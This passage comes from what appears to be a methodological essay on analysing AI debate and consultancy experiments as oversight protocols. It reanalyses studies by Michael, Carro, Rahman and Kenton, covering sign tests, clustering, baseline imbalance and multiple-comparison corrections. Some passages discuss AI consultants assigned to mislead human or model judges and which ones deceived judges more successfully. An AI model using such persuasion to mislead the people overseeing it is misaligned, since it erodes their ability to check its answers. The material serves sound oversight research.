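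Whether an advantage changes in size also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on hard questions and from 90% to 93.1% on easy ones. In percentage points, its advantage shrinks from 10 to 3.1. But the odds of a correct verdict rise by a factor of 1.5 in both cases (from 1 to 1.5, and from 9 to 13.5), so there is no interaction on the odds scale, which many statistical models of right/wrong verdicts use. A change of sign appears on both scales, because the more accurate protocol also has the higher odds.

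A third kind of claim is that an effect is present in one condition and absent in the other, for instance that debate beats consultancy with human debaters but makes no difference with GPT-4. In *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, Hudson and Shojaie (2020) argue that no reliable test of this claim exists, because data can never show that an effect is exactly zero. They propose testing whether the larger effect is at least a chosen multiple of the smaller. A researcher could also choose a margin in advance, say 3 points, and claim that debate makes practically no difference only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies within 3 points of zero.

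### The Gail–Simon test

The test starts from the assumption that there is no reversal, so debate's true lead is either zero or positive in both conditions, or zero or negative in both. With two conditions it works as follows:

1. Divide each lead by its standard error to get *z*₁ and *z*₂.
2. If they have the same sign, there is no evidence of a reversal.
3. If they have opposite signs, take the one closer to zero. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds its absolute value.

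Hudson and Shojaie write the same p-value as ½ P(χ²₁ > *t*), where *t* is the smaller of the two squared *z* values and χ²₁ is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. For significance at the 5% level, both leads must be more than 1.64 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. In the example with leads of +8 and −8, each lead is 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the interaction is significant but the sign test just misses significance (p = 0.055).

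A cutoff of 1.64 is enough for this test, rather than the stricter 1.96, even though the test has two requirements. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) explain why in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Miller whose error-bar formulas appeared earlier.) The risk of a false positive is greatest when debate's true lead is very large in one condition and exactly zero in the other. The sign of the large lead is then practically certain, so a false reversal requires only that the other estimate fall more than 1.64 standard errors below zero, which happens 5% of the time. If both true leads are zero, a false positive requires both estimates to fall more than 1.64 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions, which happens 0.5% of the time.

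This caution makes small reversals hard to detect. In the simulations in *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024), tests for a change of sign generally had much less power to detect a real effect than tests for a change in size. A non-significant sign test is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

One shortcut is to use the bootstrap, redrawing the questions many times and declaring a reversal if the two leads have opposite signs in more than 95% of redraws. Miller and colleagues show that this is valid when the two estimates are uncorrelated, though less powerful than the 1.64 rule above. When the estimates are correlated, the shortcut's false positive rate can range from near zero to near 100%. Oversight studies often produce correlated estimates, for example when two judges read the same transcripts. The 1.64 rule still works unless the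 correlation is below about −0.75.

With more than two conditions, the Gail–Simon test adds up the squared *z* values separately for positive and negative leads, then uses the smaller sum. The statistics package SAS offers a version for differences between proportions, such as the difference between two judge accuracies, and describes it in *The FREQ Procedure*. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) revisits an example from Gail and Simon's paper, where their test gives p = 0.088 and a newer one gives p = 0.040. Because the choice of test can matter, researchers comparing protocols on many tasks should choose it before seeing the results.

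Some published results meet these strict requirements. With Gemma as the judge, disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by 13.7 points on GPQA and lost to it by 19.3 points on HLE. The unpaired standard errors are 6.1 and 7.4 points, so the leads are 2.2 and 2.6 standard errors from zero. The sign test gives p = 0.013 before any correction for the number of comparisons.

### Human debaters and GPT-4

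Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and concerned science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The researchers kept only questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but that careful readers had agreed on. The judge decided when to end a session and received a small point penalty for every extra round. GPT-4 replaced the debaters or the consultant in some conditions, but the judge was human in all four.

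| Condition | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84.4% | 2.9 points |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74.0% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 68 | 78.2% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80.3% | 4.6 points |

The study gives accuracies in whole percentages, and the correct verdicts in the table are the whole numbers that fit them. For human debate both 129 and 130 would fit, but the researchers' classification of the judges' errors settles it, since its percentages only make sense with 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. (One appendix table lists 155 human debates, but only 154 fits the total of 413.)

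With human debaters, debate leads by 10.5 points, with a standard error of 5.3 and a 95% interval from about zero to 21. The researchers' test for comparing two proportions gives p = 0.04 because it pools both protocols to estimate the noise, which makes the estimate slightly smaller here. If one more of the 154 debates had ended in a wrong verdict, the same test would have given p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

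With GPT-4, debate trails by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 6.4 and an interval from −15 to +10. The researchers report finding no difference between the protocols in this setting, which accurately describes their test. But the top of the interval is close to the lead they observed with human debaters, so the data are also compatible with debate helping nearly as much when GPT-4 argues.

The interaction is 10.5 − (−2.1) = 12.6 points, or 12 from the rounded percentages. Its standard error is √(5.3² + 6.4²) = 8.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from −4 to +29 (p = 0.13). The p-value is almost the same on the odds scale. The study's best estimate is a large change in debate's advantage, but it does not establish that the advantage changed at all.

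The evidence for a reversal is weaker still. Debate's lead with human debaters is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which exceeds the required 1.64. Its deficit with GPT-4 is only 0.33 standard errors below zero, so the sign test gives p = 0.37. Debate would have had to trail by about 10.5 points with GPT-4 to pass the test with this many sessions. The two leads have opposite signs in about 62% of redraws in a normal approximation to the bootstrap.

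### Nineteen judges and a changing experiment

These calculations treat the 413 verdicts as independent, but they are not, because most stories have several questions and some questions are repeated. The 154 human debates cover only about 107 different questions. The researchers compared the variation in verdicts within stories and questions with the overall variation, and found little sign that the story or question had much effect on the verdict. This is somewhat reassuring, but with fewer than three sessions per story on average, the check could easily miss a moderate effect.

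Differences in skill between judges are a bigger concern. The two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. Without those debates, accuracy under human debate falls from 84% to 80%. Removing the two best judges after seeing the results is not a fair way to estimate accuracy, since some of their success will have been luck, but it shows how much the average can depend on who judged. If these two had judged many debates and few consultancies, some of debate's lead would reflect their skill.

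Michael and colleagues fitted a model that gives every judge a general level of skill and a separate adjustment for each of the four conditions. Debate's advantage with human debaters remained significant, though only just (p = 0.0487). The model's estimates also imply a somewhat larger interaction than the raw counts do. But the researchers tested each condition only against human debate, so they report no test of the interaction or of the difference between the two GPT-4 conditions.

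In the same statistical model, the judge's skill affected accuracy much more in GPT-4 consultancies than in human debates. In human debates, judges one standard deviation below and above average skill would be right about 79% and 90% of the time. In GPT-4 consultancies, the figures are 52% and 97%. Apparently only some judges learned to tell when GPT-4 was misleading them, so accuracy in this condition depends heavily on who took part.

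Suppose each of the 19 participants judged four GPT-4 consultancies, which matches the total of 76, and two verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of 0.3, roughly what the model implies. The clustering formula multiplies the variance by 1.9, which raises the standard error for that condition from 4.6 to 6.3 points. The interval for the interaction widens to about −6 to +31, even if the other three conditions have no clustering. Having the same people judge in every condition would not cancel out this kind of skill, because it is specific to one condition.

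The conditions also ran at different times. Human debates began in February, consultancy in June and debates with GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. When regular feedback sessions started, the participants were experienced with human debates but still learning to judge consultancies and GPT-4. Their inexperience may have lowered accuracy in the newer conditions, which would exaggerate debate's lead with human debaters. But the human debates include the earliest sessions, when everyone was new to the task, which would understate that lead. Adjusting for each judge's skill does not remove either effect, because judges improve with practice.

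A fairer comparison would use only the sessions from July and August, when all four conditions were running, though the sample would be smaller. The researchers released their data, so others could run this comparison and test the interaction while accounting for clustering by judge and story. Later experiments with human judges could avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to conditions from the start.

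### Did more skilled debaters make the difference?

Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to the debaters' skill. Two skilled debaters expose each other's errors, so the judge learns more. A skilled consultant defending the wrong answer is better at hiding the evidence against it, and no opponent is there to bring it up. Replacing GPT-4 with human debaters should therefore raise accuracy under debate and lower it under consultancy. If this is right, debate's advantage should grow as AI systems become more persuasive, so the result matters even though newer models have long overtaken GPT-4.

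The averages fit this account. Accuracy is 6.3 points higher with humans than with GPT-4 under debate, and 6.3 points lower under consultancy. But both intervals include zero, running from −4 to +17 for debate and from −19 to +6 for consultancy. The account predicts a change of sign, so the Gail–Simon test applies here too, and it gives p = 0.16. The two changes differ by 12.6 points, which is the same interaction as before, so they add no new evidence.

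The consultancy sessions provide better evidence. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time with human consultants and 87% with GPT-4. The study does not report the number of sessions on each side, but if half the consultants in each condition were defending the wrong answer, the 27-point gap has an interval of about 9 to 45 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even allowing for some clustering by judge. Human consultants do seem to have been better at deceiving the judges than GPT-4 was.

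Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The pattern was reversed with human consultants (60% and about 88%). The interaction is about 41 points, with an interval of roughly 17 to 65, so the effect of honesty clearly differed between human consultants and GPT-4. But the sign test does not reach significance (p = 0.07), because the 13-point gap with GPT-4 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

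GPT-4 may have been a poor liar for reasons other than a lack of general skill. The researchers suggest that its training to be helpful and honest may have been partly responsible, and that better prompts might have made it more persuasive. Judges also developed tricks that worked on GPT-4, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave away the correct answer. About a third of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for human debaters. An experiment with only two kinds of debater cannot separate general skill from these other differences.

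The classification of the judges' errors supports the account only indirectly. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the debater defending the correct answer had not made good use of important evidence, which the researchers expect to become rarer as debaters improve. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which the researchers expect to become more common. These percentages come from 11 debates and 13 consultancies, and they describe how judges went wrong with only one group of debaters. The forecast depends on an assumption about who gains more from greater skill. The researchers acknowledge that a better debater defending the wrong answer would also be harder to refute. A direct test would vary skill in several steps within one kind of debater, keep the judges and questions the same, and measure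 whether debate's lead over consultancy grows at each step.

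## Reversals between human and model judges

Unlike Michael and colleagues, who changed the debaters and kept the judge human, Carro and colleagues kept the debaters the same and changed the judge. They conclude that debate makes people more accurate, while weaker AI models mostly show no comparable improvement and sometimes get worse.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific topics. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Each judge gave a first answer, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended an assigned answer, and then gave a final answer. Each person judged only one session. The researchers report more than 75,000 model verdicts from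 over 40 experiments and 507 human verdicts, although the five groups in their tables add up to 493.

The table shows the main results. The gained and lost answers are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Judge | Protocol | Verdicts | Right before | Right after | Gained / lost | Uncorrected p | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 / 4 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
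| People | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 / 18 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 198 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 / 2 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 190 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 / 17 | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 192 | 84.4% | 76.6% | 7 / 22 | 0.008 | 0.041 |

The reported p-values already include a Holm correction for the number of tests, so they need no further correction. The uncorrected values come from applying the exact McNemar test to the gained and lost answers. The reported value is six times the uncorrected one for GPT-5.2 and four times for Sonnet 4 under debate. These factors fit the researchers' description of a separate family of tests for each research question, with eight tests in GPT-5.2's family and five in Sonnet 4's. It means little that one result falls below 0.05 and the other above it, because this depends on how the tests are grouped.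 In a single family of 13 tests, the two values would be about 0.08 and 0.15.

### Two groups that started ten points apart

Two separate before-and-after tests are the basis for the finding that debate helps people and consultancy does not. As with the human and GPT-4 debaters, separate tests do not show that the protocols differ. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, but the counts are enough to run one.

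After the sessions, 53 of the 92 debate judges were right, compared with 39 of the 80 consultancy judges. The difference is 8.9 points in favor of debate, with an interval from −6 to +24 (p = 0.24). Debate looks much better when the groups are compared by how much their accuracy changed over the sessions. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points among debate judges and fell by 2.5 among consultancy judges, a difference of 18.8 points with an interval from 2 to 36 (p = 0.03).

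The two analyses give different results because the debate group started ten points lower. Neither protocol can have caused that gap, since the judges gave their first answers before either session began. If both groups came from the same population, the gap was due to chance, and a gap at least this large would occur about 19% of the time. A group that happens to guess badly the first time will usually do better when it reconsiders, even if the new information is worthless, because of regression to the mean. The debate group's start looks unusually low, since the other four groups of human judges all started between 50% and 52%.

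Both analyses are special cases of one formula. Let *F* be the difference between the groups in final accuracy, *S* the difference in starting accuracy, and *b* the share of a starting difference that would normally persist to the end. Then

adjusted lead = *F* − *b* × *S*.

Comparing final accuracies assumes that none of the initial ten-point gap would have remained (*b* = 0), while comparing changes assumes that all of it would have (*b* = 1). Estimating *b* from how well a judge's first answer predicts the final one within each protocol gives 0.36. The adjusted lead is therefore 8.9 + 0.36 × 9.9 = 12.4 points, with an interval from about −2 to +27 (p = 0.09).

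If judges are randomly assigned to protocols, all three analyses are correct on average over many repeated experiments. But when the groups start with a gap like this one, comparing changes unfairly favours the group that started lower. The adjusted analysis is therefore the better choice under random assignment, and it is usually also the most precise. Researchers should choose it before seeing the data, because the choice of analysis here moves the p-value from 0.24 to 0.03.

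Participants may not have been assigned to protocols at random. Carro and colleagues report randomly assigning them to subtopics, but not to protocols. They describe the conditions as five experiments, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. They also dropped about a quarter of the roughly 690 people they recruited, some for failing an attention check after the session. If the groups differed in some lasting way, more of the starting gap would persist, and the comparison of changes would be closer to the truth.

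This choice matters less in a larger sample from the same study. In two other conditions, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Including these people brings the number of debate judges to 324. The judges' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10.2 points with an interval from 5 to 16. This is strong evidence that people were more accurate after a debate than before it, though the gain is smaller than the headline 16 points.

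In this larger sample, debate leads consultancy by 9.9 points in final accuracy (p = 0.11) and by 12.7 points in change from starting accuracy (p = 0.10). The two analyses now nearly agree because the starting accuracies are only three points apart. Debate probably helped these judges more than consultancy, but the consultancy group, with only 80 people, is too small to establish this.

### A high start can turn a gain into a loss

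The contrast between people and Sonnet 4 looks like a clear reversal. Debate raises people's scores by 16.3 points over their own first answers and lowers Sonnet 4's by 6.3 points. These changes are 3.3 and 2.6 standard errors from zero, so the sign test gives p = 0.005.

But Sonnet 4 started at 85%, so it had far more room to fall than to rise. Splitting the judges by whether their first answer was right shows how much this matters.

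| Judge | Protocol | Right at first and still right | Wrong at first and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| People | Consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 145 of 162 (90%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 140 of 162 (86%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 166 of 168 (99%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

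After a debate, people and Sonnet 4 kept right answers at almost the same rate. People corrected wrong answers more often, but the interval for the 17-point difference runs from about −2 to +36 points. If people had started at Sonnet 4's 85% accuracy and kept and corrected answers at their own rates, they would have ended at 81%, a loss of about 4 points. If Sonnet 4 had started at 41% and kept and corrected answers at its own rates, it would have gained about 6 points. Whether accuracy rises or falls after a debate therefore depends on the starting accuracy as well as on the judge.

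This calculation is only a rough guide, because the few questions that Sonnet 4 gets wrong are probably harder than the many that people get wrong. Still, it means the change of sign is weak evidence that people are better at judging debates. Whatever its cause, the loss matters to a developer deciding whether to show debates to a model that is already 85% accurate.

The reversal also disappears when debate is compared with consultancy instead of with the judge's first answer. Sonnet 4's final accuracy was 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy is 2.4 points with Sonnet 4 (interval −6 to +11) and 8.9 points with human judges, so both point estimates favor debate.

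In the table, human judges were no more likely to correct a wrong first answer under debate than under consultancy. Debate did better because judges who started out right were more likely to stay right (89%, compared with 56% under consultancy). A likely reason is that half the consultants defended the false statement with nobody to contradict them.

### Did debate help GPT-5.2 and hurt Sonnet 4?

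GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 read the same debates and both started at about 85% accuracy, but GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points while Sonnet 4 lost 6.3. Starting accuracy therefore cannot explain the difference. The interaction is 11.9 points, with an interval from about 6 to 18, and the pair passes the sign test with p = 0.005.

However, these are the largest gain and the largest loss among the five proprietary models that Carro and colleagues tested without assigning them a belief. Of the other three, Gemini 3 Flash gained 3.0 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o lost 0.5 and 1.5 points. The version of the Gail–Simon test for several conditions accounts for the selection of the two extremes by including all five judges. It gives p = 0.035, which is still significant but much less convincing.

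Even that value is correct only if all the verdicts are independent. The 198 verdicts from GPT-5.2 cover about 100 pairs of statements, because the model judged each debate twice, with the same arguments in opposite orders. If the two verdicts on a debate always changed together, the variance would double, and the test for the five judges would give p = 0.18. The true p-value lies between these two, and calculating it would require the verdicts on each debate.

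Carro and colleagues justify treating the verdicts as independent by reporting a correlation of at most 0.04 between final verdicts on the same topic. But verdicts on the same arguments could be far more correlated than that. For three small open-source judges, the researchers did group the verdicts by claim. Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.6 points, about twice as much as Sonnet 4, but the loss was not significant (p = 0.17, after correction for a larger family of 18 tests). Gemma-3-4B's loss of 24.8 points was significant.

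Gemma's result shows that accuracy can fall after a debate, so the uncertainty is mainly about the gains in accuracy. When the Gail–Simon test includes all eight judges, the p-value is about 0.006 if the verdicts are independent and about 0.11 if each pair of verdicts counts as one observation.

The same problem limits what the full set of 75,000 model verdicts can show, because they cover only 100 pairs of statements, with an average of 750 verdicts per pair. If two verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of *r*, the clustering formula implies that the data can't be more informative than 100/*r* independent verdicts, however many more are collected on those pairs. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 500.

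### Giving the models a wrong belief

To make the models start closer to people, Carro and colleagues also gave them beliefs through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the task. Each model judged every debate twice, once after being told the true general belief (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist) and once after being told the false one. All five proprietary models then started between 50% and 54%.

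With these starting points, debate no longer looks harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points, almost exactly the gain in the larger sample of human judges, and GPT-4o gained 7.1. Both gains are significant after correction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about one point each and Sonnet 4 lost 1.5, but none of these three changes is significant. The models that benefit most also differ, since GPT-5.2 had the largest gain without an assigned belief. These results do not support a general rule that people benefit from debate and models do not.

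The average for Sonnet 4 also hides a reversal between debate and consultancy:

| Belief given to Sonnet 4 | After debate | After consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 93.4% | 75.0% | +18.4 (interval +12 to +25) |
| False | 8.1% | 21.0% | −12.9 (interval −20 to −6) |

Both leads are more than 3.7 standard errors from zero. Even if the variance were twice as large, the sign test would still give p = 0.004, which makes this the best-supported reversal in the study. The reversal may arise because a lone consultant persuades the judge fairly often and is right half the time, so consultancy pulls accuracy towards 50%, whether it starts above or below. In a debate, each argument has a reply, and Sonnet 4 mostly stays with the belief it was given.

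It is uncertain how far this applies to real oversight. Carro and colleagues instructed the model to judge only from its assigned belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge, and to change its mind only for sufficiently strong reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle these competing instructions. People who naturally held mistaken beliefs did not show the same reversal. Debate led consultancy by 11.9 points among people who held the true general belief and by 10.1 among those who held the false one, although both intervals include zero.

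### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with stronger beliefs and collected more verdicts. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, both before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

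| Judges | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Debate's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 60.0% | +10.0 | +4 to +16 |
| Mainstream | 71.1% | 55.9% | +15.2 | +6 to +24 |
| Sceptical | 69.0% | 64.3% | +4.7 | −4 to +14 |

The intervals treat the sessions as independent. Debate's lead is statistically significant only for mainstream judges, but the difference in its lead between mainstream judges and sceptics is 10.4 points, with an interval from −2 to +23 (p = 0.10). Rahman and colleagues tested this difference in a model that allows for repeated verdicts by the same person. In that model, the effect of debate on the odds of a correct verdict was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). The data therefore do not establish that debate's advantage differs between the groups. Debate leads in both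 groups, so there is no sign of a reversal.

Debate's overall 10-point lead over consultancy is more reliable. The starting accuracies were close, at 63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy, so the lead is similar, at 8.3 points, when measured by change from starting accuracy. Each person judged several claims, on average about nine under debate and seven under consultancy, so verdicts by the same person may be correlated. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of them, the interval for the 10-point lead would still run from about 2 to 18 points.

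A larger concern is that the debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected than the consultancy judges. All 68 participants judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two groups had similar starting accuracy, but that does not rule out an advantage, because it measures what people already believed about the claims rather than how well they weigh arguments. A fair test would assign people at random and vary which protocol came first.

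Like Carro and colleagues' results, these results suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy comes mainly from helping judges who start out right stay right. Those judges kept the right answer in 85% of debates and 69% of consultancies, while judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 45% of debates and 46% of consultancies. The two studies agree despite using different topics, debaters and participants. But both used assigned consultancy, so debate's advantage might not hold against open consultancy.

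Rahman and colleagues also replaced the people with model judges, and debate beat consultancy with every kind they tried. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen-2.5-7B 70.7%, close to the human figure. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges, its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%. Debate also led consultancy slightly in Carro and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief. Neither study shows that people are more accurate with one protocol and ordinary, uninstructed models with the other.

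The later NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate claims and reports that debate leads by 4 to 10 points among human judges across the two subjects. The range suggests that the size of the advantage depends on the subject, but debate again leads in both.

### When judges expect the model to be right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used open rather than assigned consultancy, and its judges knew that the AI system was right most of the time but not always. A version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time on the questions. The judges saw the model's answer and could question the model freely. Half of them, chosen at random, first read its arguments for both possible answers, which is similar to double consultancy.

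The first experiment had 192 participants. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. It may have also made them less accurate when the model was right. The model was right on three quarters of the questions, so a loss of 3 points on those would cancel a gain of 9 points on the rest. Alternatively, there may have been a small overall gain that went undetected. With 96 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.28 standard deviations of participants' scores either way. The researchers had planned for 85% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but that was for testing whether people working with the model would beat the model alone, not for comparing these two groups.

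In the second experiment, everyone could check the model's answers online, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage from the guidance. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

How often the consultant is right could matter more than who the judge is. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges were correct in 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the right answer and 37% where it defended the wrong one. If those rates stayed the same and the consultant was right 75% of the time, the earlier calculation for open consultancy would give an accuracy of 72%, slightly above the 70% for debate. Open consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. In practice the rates would probably shift too,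 because people tend to defer more to an adviser they know is usually right, including when it is wrong.

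## Many comparisons in one study

The results for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 in Carro and colleagues' study fell on different sides of the 5% line partly because of how the researchers had grouped their tests. Grouping matters because a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when two protocols are truly equal, and a study that runs many tests has many chances to get one. For *m* independent tests of equal protocols,

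chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

If there are no real differences and *m* independent tests each use a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*m*. This is 37% for nine tests, 86% for 39 and 99.9% for 135. The average number of false positives is 0.05*m*, or about two in 39 tests and seven in 135.

Tests in an oversight study are rarely independent, because they usually share questions. This sharing doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it tends to make them cluster in the same studies. Most studies then have few or none, while an unlucky set of questions can produce several in the same direction, which look like consistent evidence.

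### Three correction rules

The simplest rule is Bonferroni's, under which a result from one of *m* tests is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/*m*. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 5%, however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

Sture Holm published a less strict rule in 1979 that gives the same guarantee:

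1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, until the largest faces 0.05 itself.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Everything before it is significant, and it and everything after it are not.

Suppose that *k* of the tests compare protocols that are truly equal. Just before the rule produces its first false positive, all *k* of those tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* p-values falls below that threshold is at most 5%, so the chance of any false positive is also at most 5%.

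Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a rule in 1995 with a different aim. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *i* the threshold 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even any that missed their own thresholds.

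Four invented p-values are enough to separate the rules.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125, passes | 0.0125, passes | 0.0125, passes |
| 0.015 | 0.0125, fails | 0.0167, passes | 0.025, passes |
| 0.030 | 0.0125, fails | 0.025, fails | 0.0375, passes |
| 0.200 | 0.0125, fails | not reached | 0.05, fails |

Bonferroni's and Holm's rules work no matter how the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version works for any relationship between the tests by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 2.8 for nine tests.

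### Choosing the family

All three rules depend on the family, the set of tests that share the correction. Chandrahas argues that the family should contain every comparison the researchers performed, including unreported ones. His example is a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. A ranking of nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After a Holm correction over all 36, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models are not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

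Recalculating those three gaps with the unpaired formula gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so all three would be significant if tested alone. Holm's rule gives the same result for these gaps whether it is applied to all 36 gaps or only to the eight neighbouring pairs, because the other 28 gaps are so large that they pass first and don't affect the thresholds for the remaining eight. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule would declare all 36 gaps significant, since even the largest p-value is below 0.05.

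Under Holm's rule, the threshold for a p-value is 0.05 divided by the number of p-values in the family that are at least as large, counting itself. Clearly significant results therefore do not make the threshold stricter for a doubtful one. A reader can also judge one result without knowing every other p-value in the study.

The right family of tests also depends on the claim. With four judges, a false positive on any of the four tests could support the claim "Debate helps at least one of these judges", so it needs a correction for four tests. The claim "Debate helps every one of these judges" needs no correction if all four tests must reach the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one judge gains nothing, and the claim can pass only if that judge's test gives a false positive.

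### Nine tasks and four judges

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues shows how quickly the comparisons multiply. Its models are long out of date, so its accuracies are mainly of historical interest. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each of nine tasks contributed 128 questions:

- Three extractive tasks, in which only the debaters and consultants see a text: QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA with an expert's explanation of the answer.
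- Five closed tasks with no hidden text: MMLU, grade-school mathematics with solutions written as code, logical deductions (PrOntoQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and ordinary GPQA.
- One multimodal task, MMMU, with college-level questions about images. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

Debates lasted three rounds. For each turn, the debater wrote four versions of its argument and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The experiments required about five million model calls but covered only 1,152 questions, which limits how widely the results apply.

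The extractive tasks used four protocols: debate, assigned consultancy, the unaided judge, and a judge who reads the text. These form six pairs, which gives 24 comparisons across four judges. The closed tasks used three protocols, which form three pairs and give 12 comparisons across the four judges. The multimodal task adds three, for a total of 39. Testing each task separately would give 135 comparisons: 72 on the extractive tasks, 60 on the closed tasks, and 3 on the multimodal task. Kenton and colleagues computed p-values by task type and judge, which implies a family of 39 comparisons, though they also charted accuracy on individual tasks.

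They used a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps or keeps the two protocols' scores on each question, then recomputes the difference in accuracy. After 10,000 rounds, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. The smallest two-sided p-value this can produce is about 0.0002, which is below the Bonferroni threshold even for 135 tests (0.00037), so a very clear result can pass.

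The table gives the verdicts at the 5% level, before any correction.

| Task type | Judge | Debate against assigned consultancy | Debate against the unaided judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Gemma 7B | Debate better | Debate no better |
| | GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | Debate better |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate better |
| Closed | Gemma 7B | Debate better | Debate worse |
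| | GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | Not significant (p = 0.1) |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |
| Multimodal | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Conflicting statements | Not significant (p = 0.11) |

On the extractive tasks, every judge, including Gemma, did best when it read the text itself. Debate recovered only part of the performance lost when the judge couldn't see the text.

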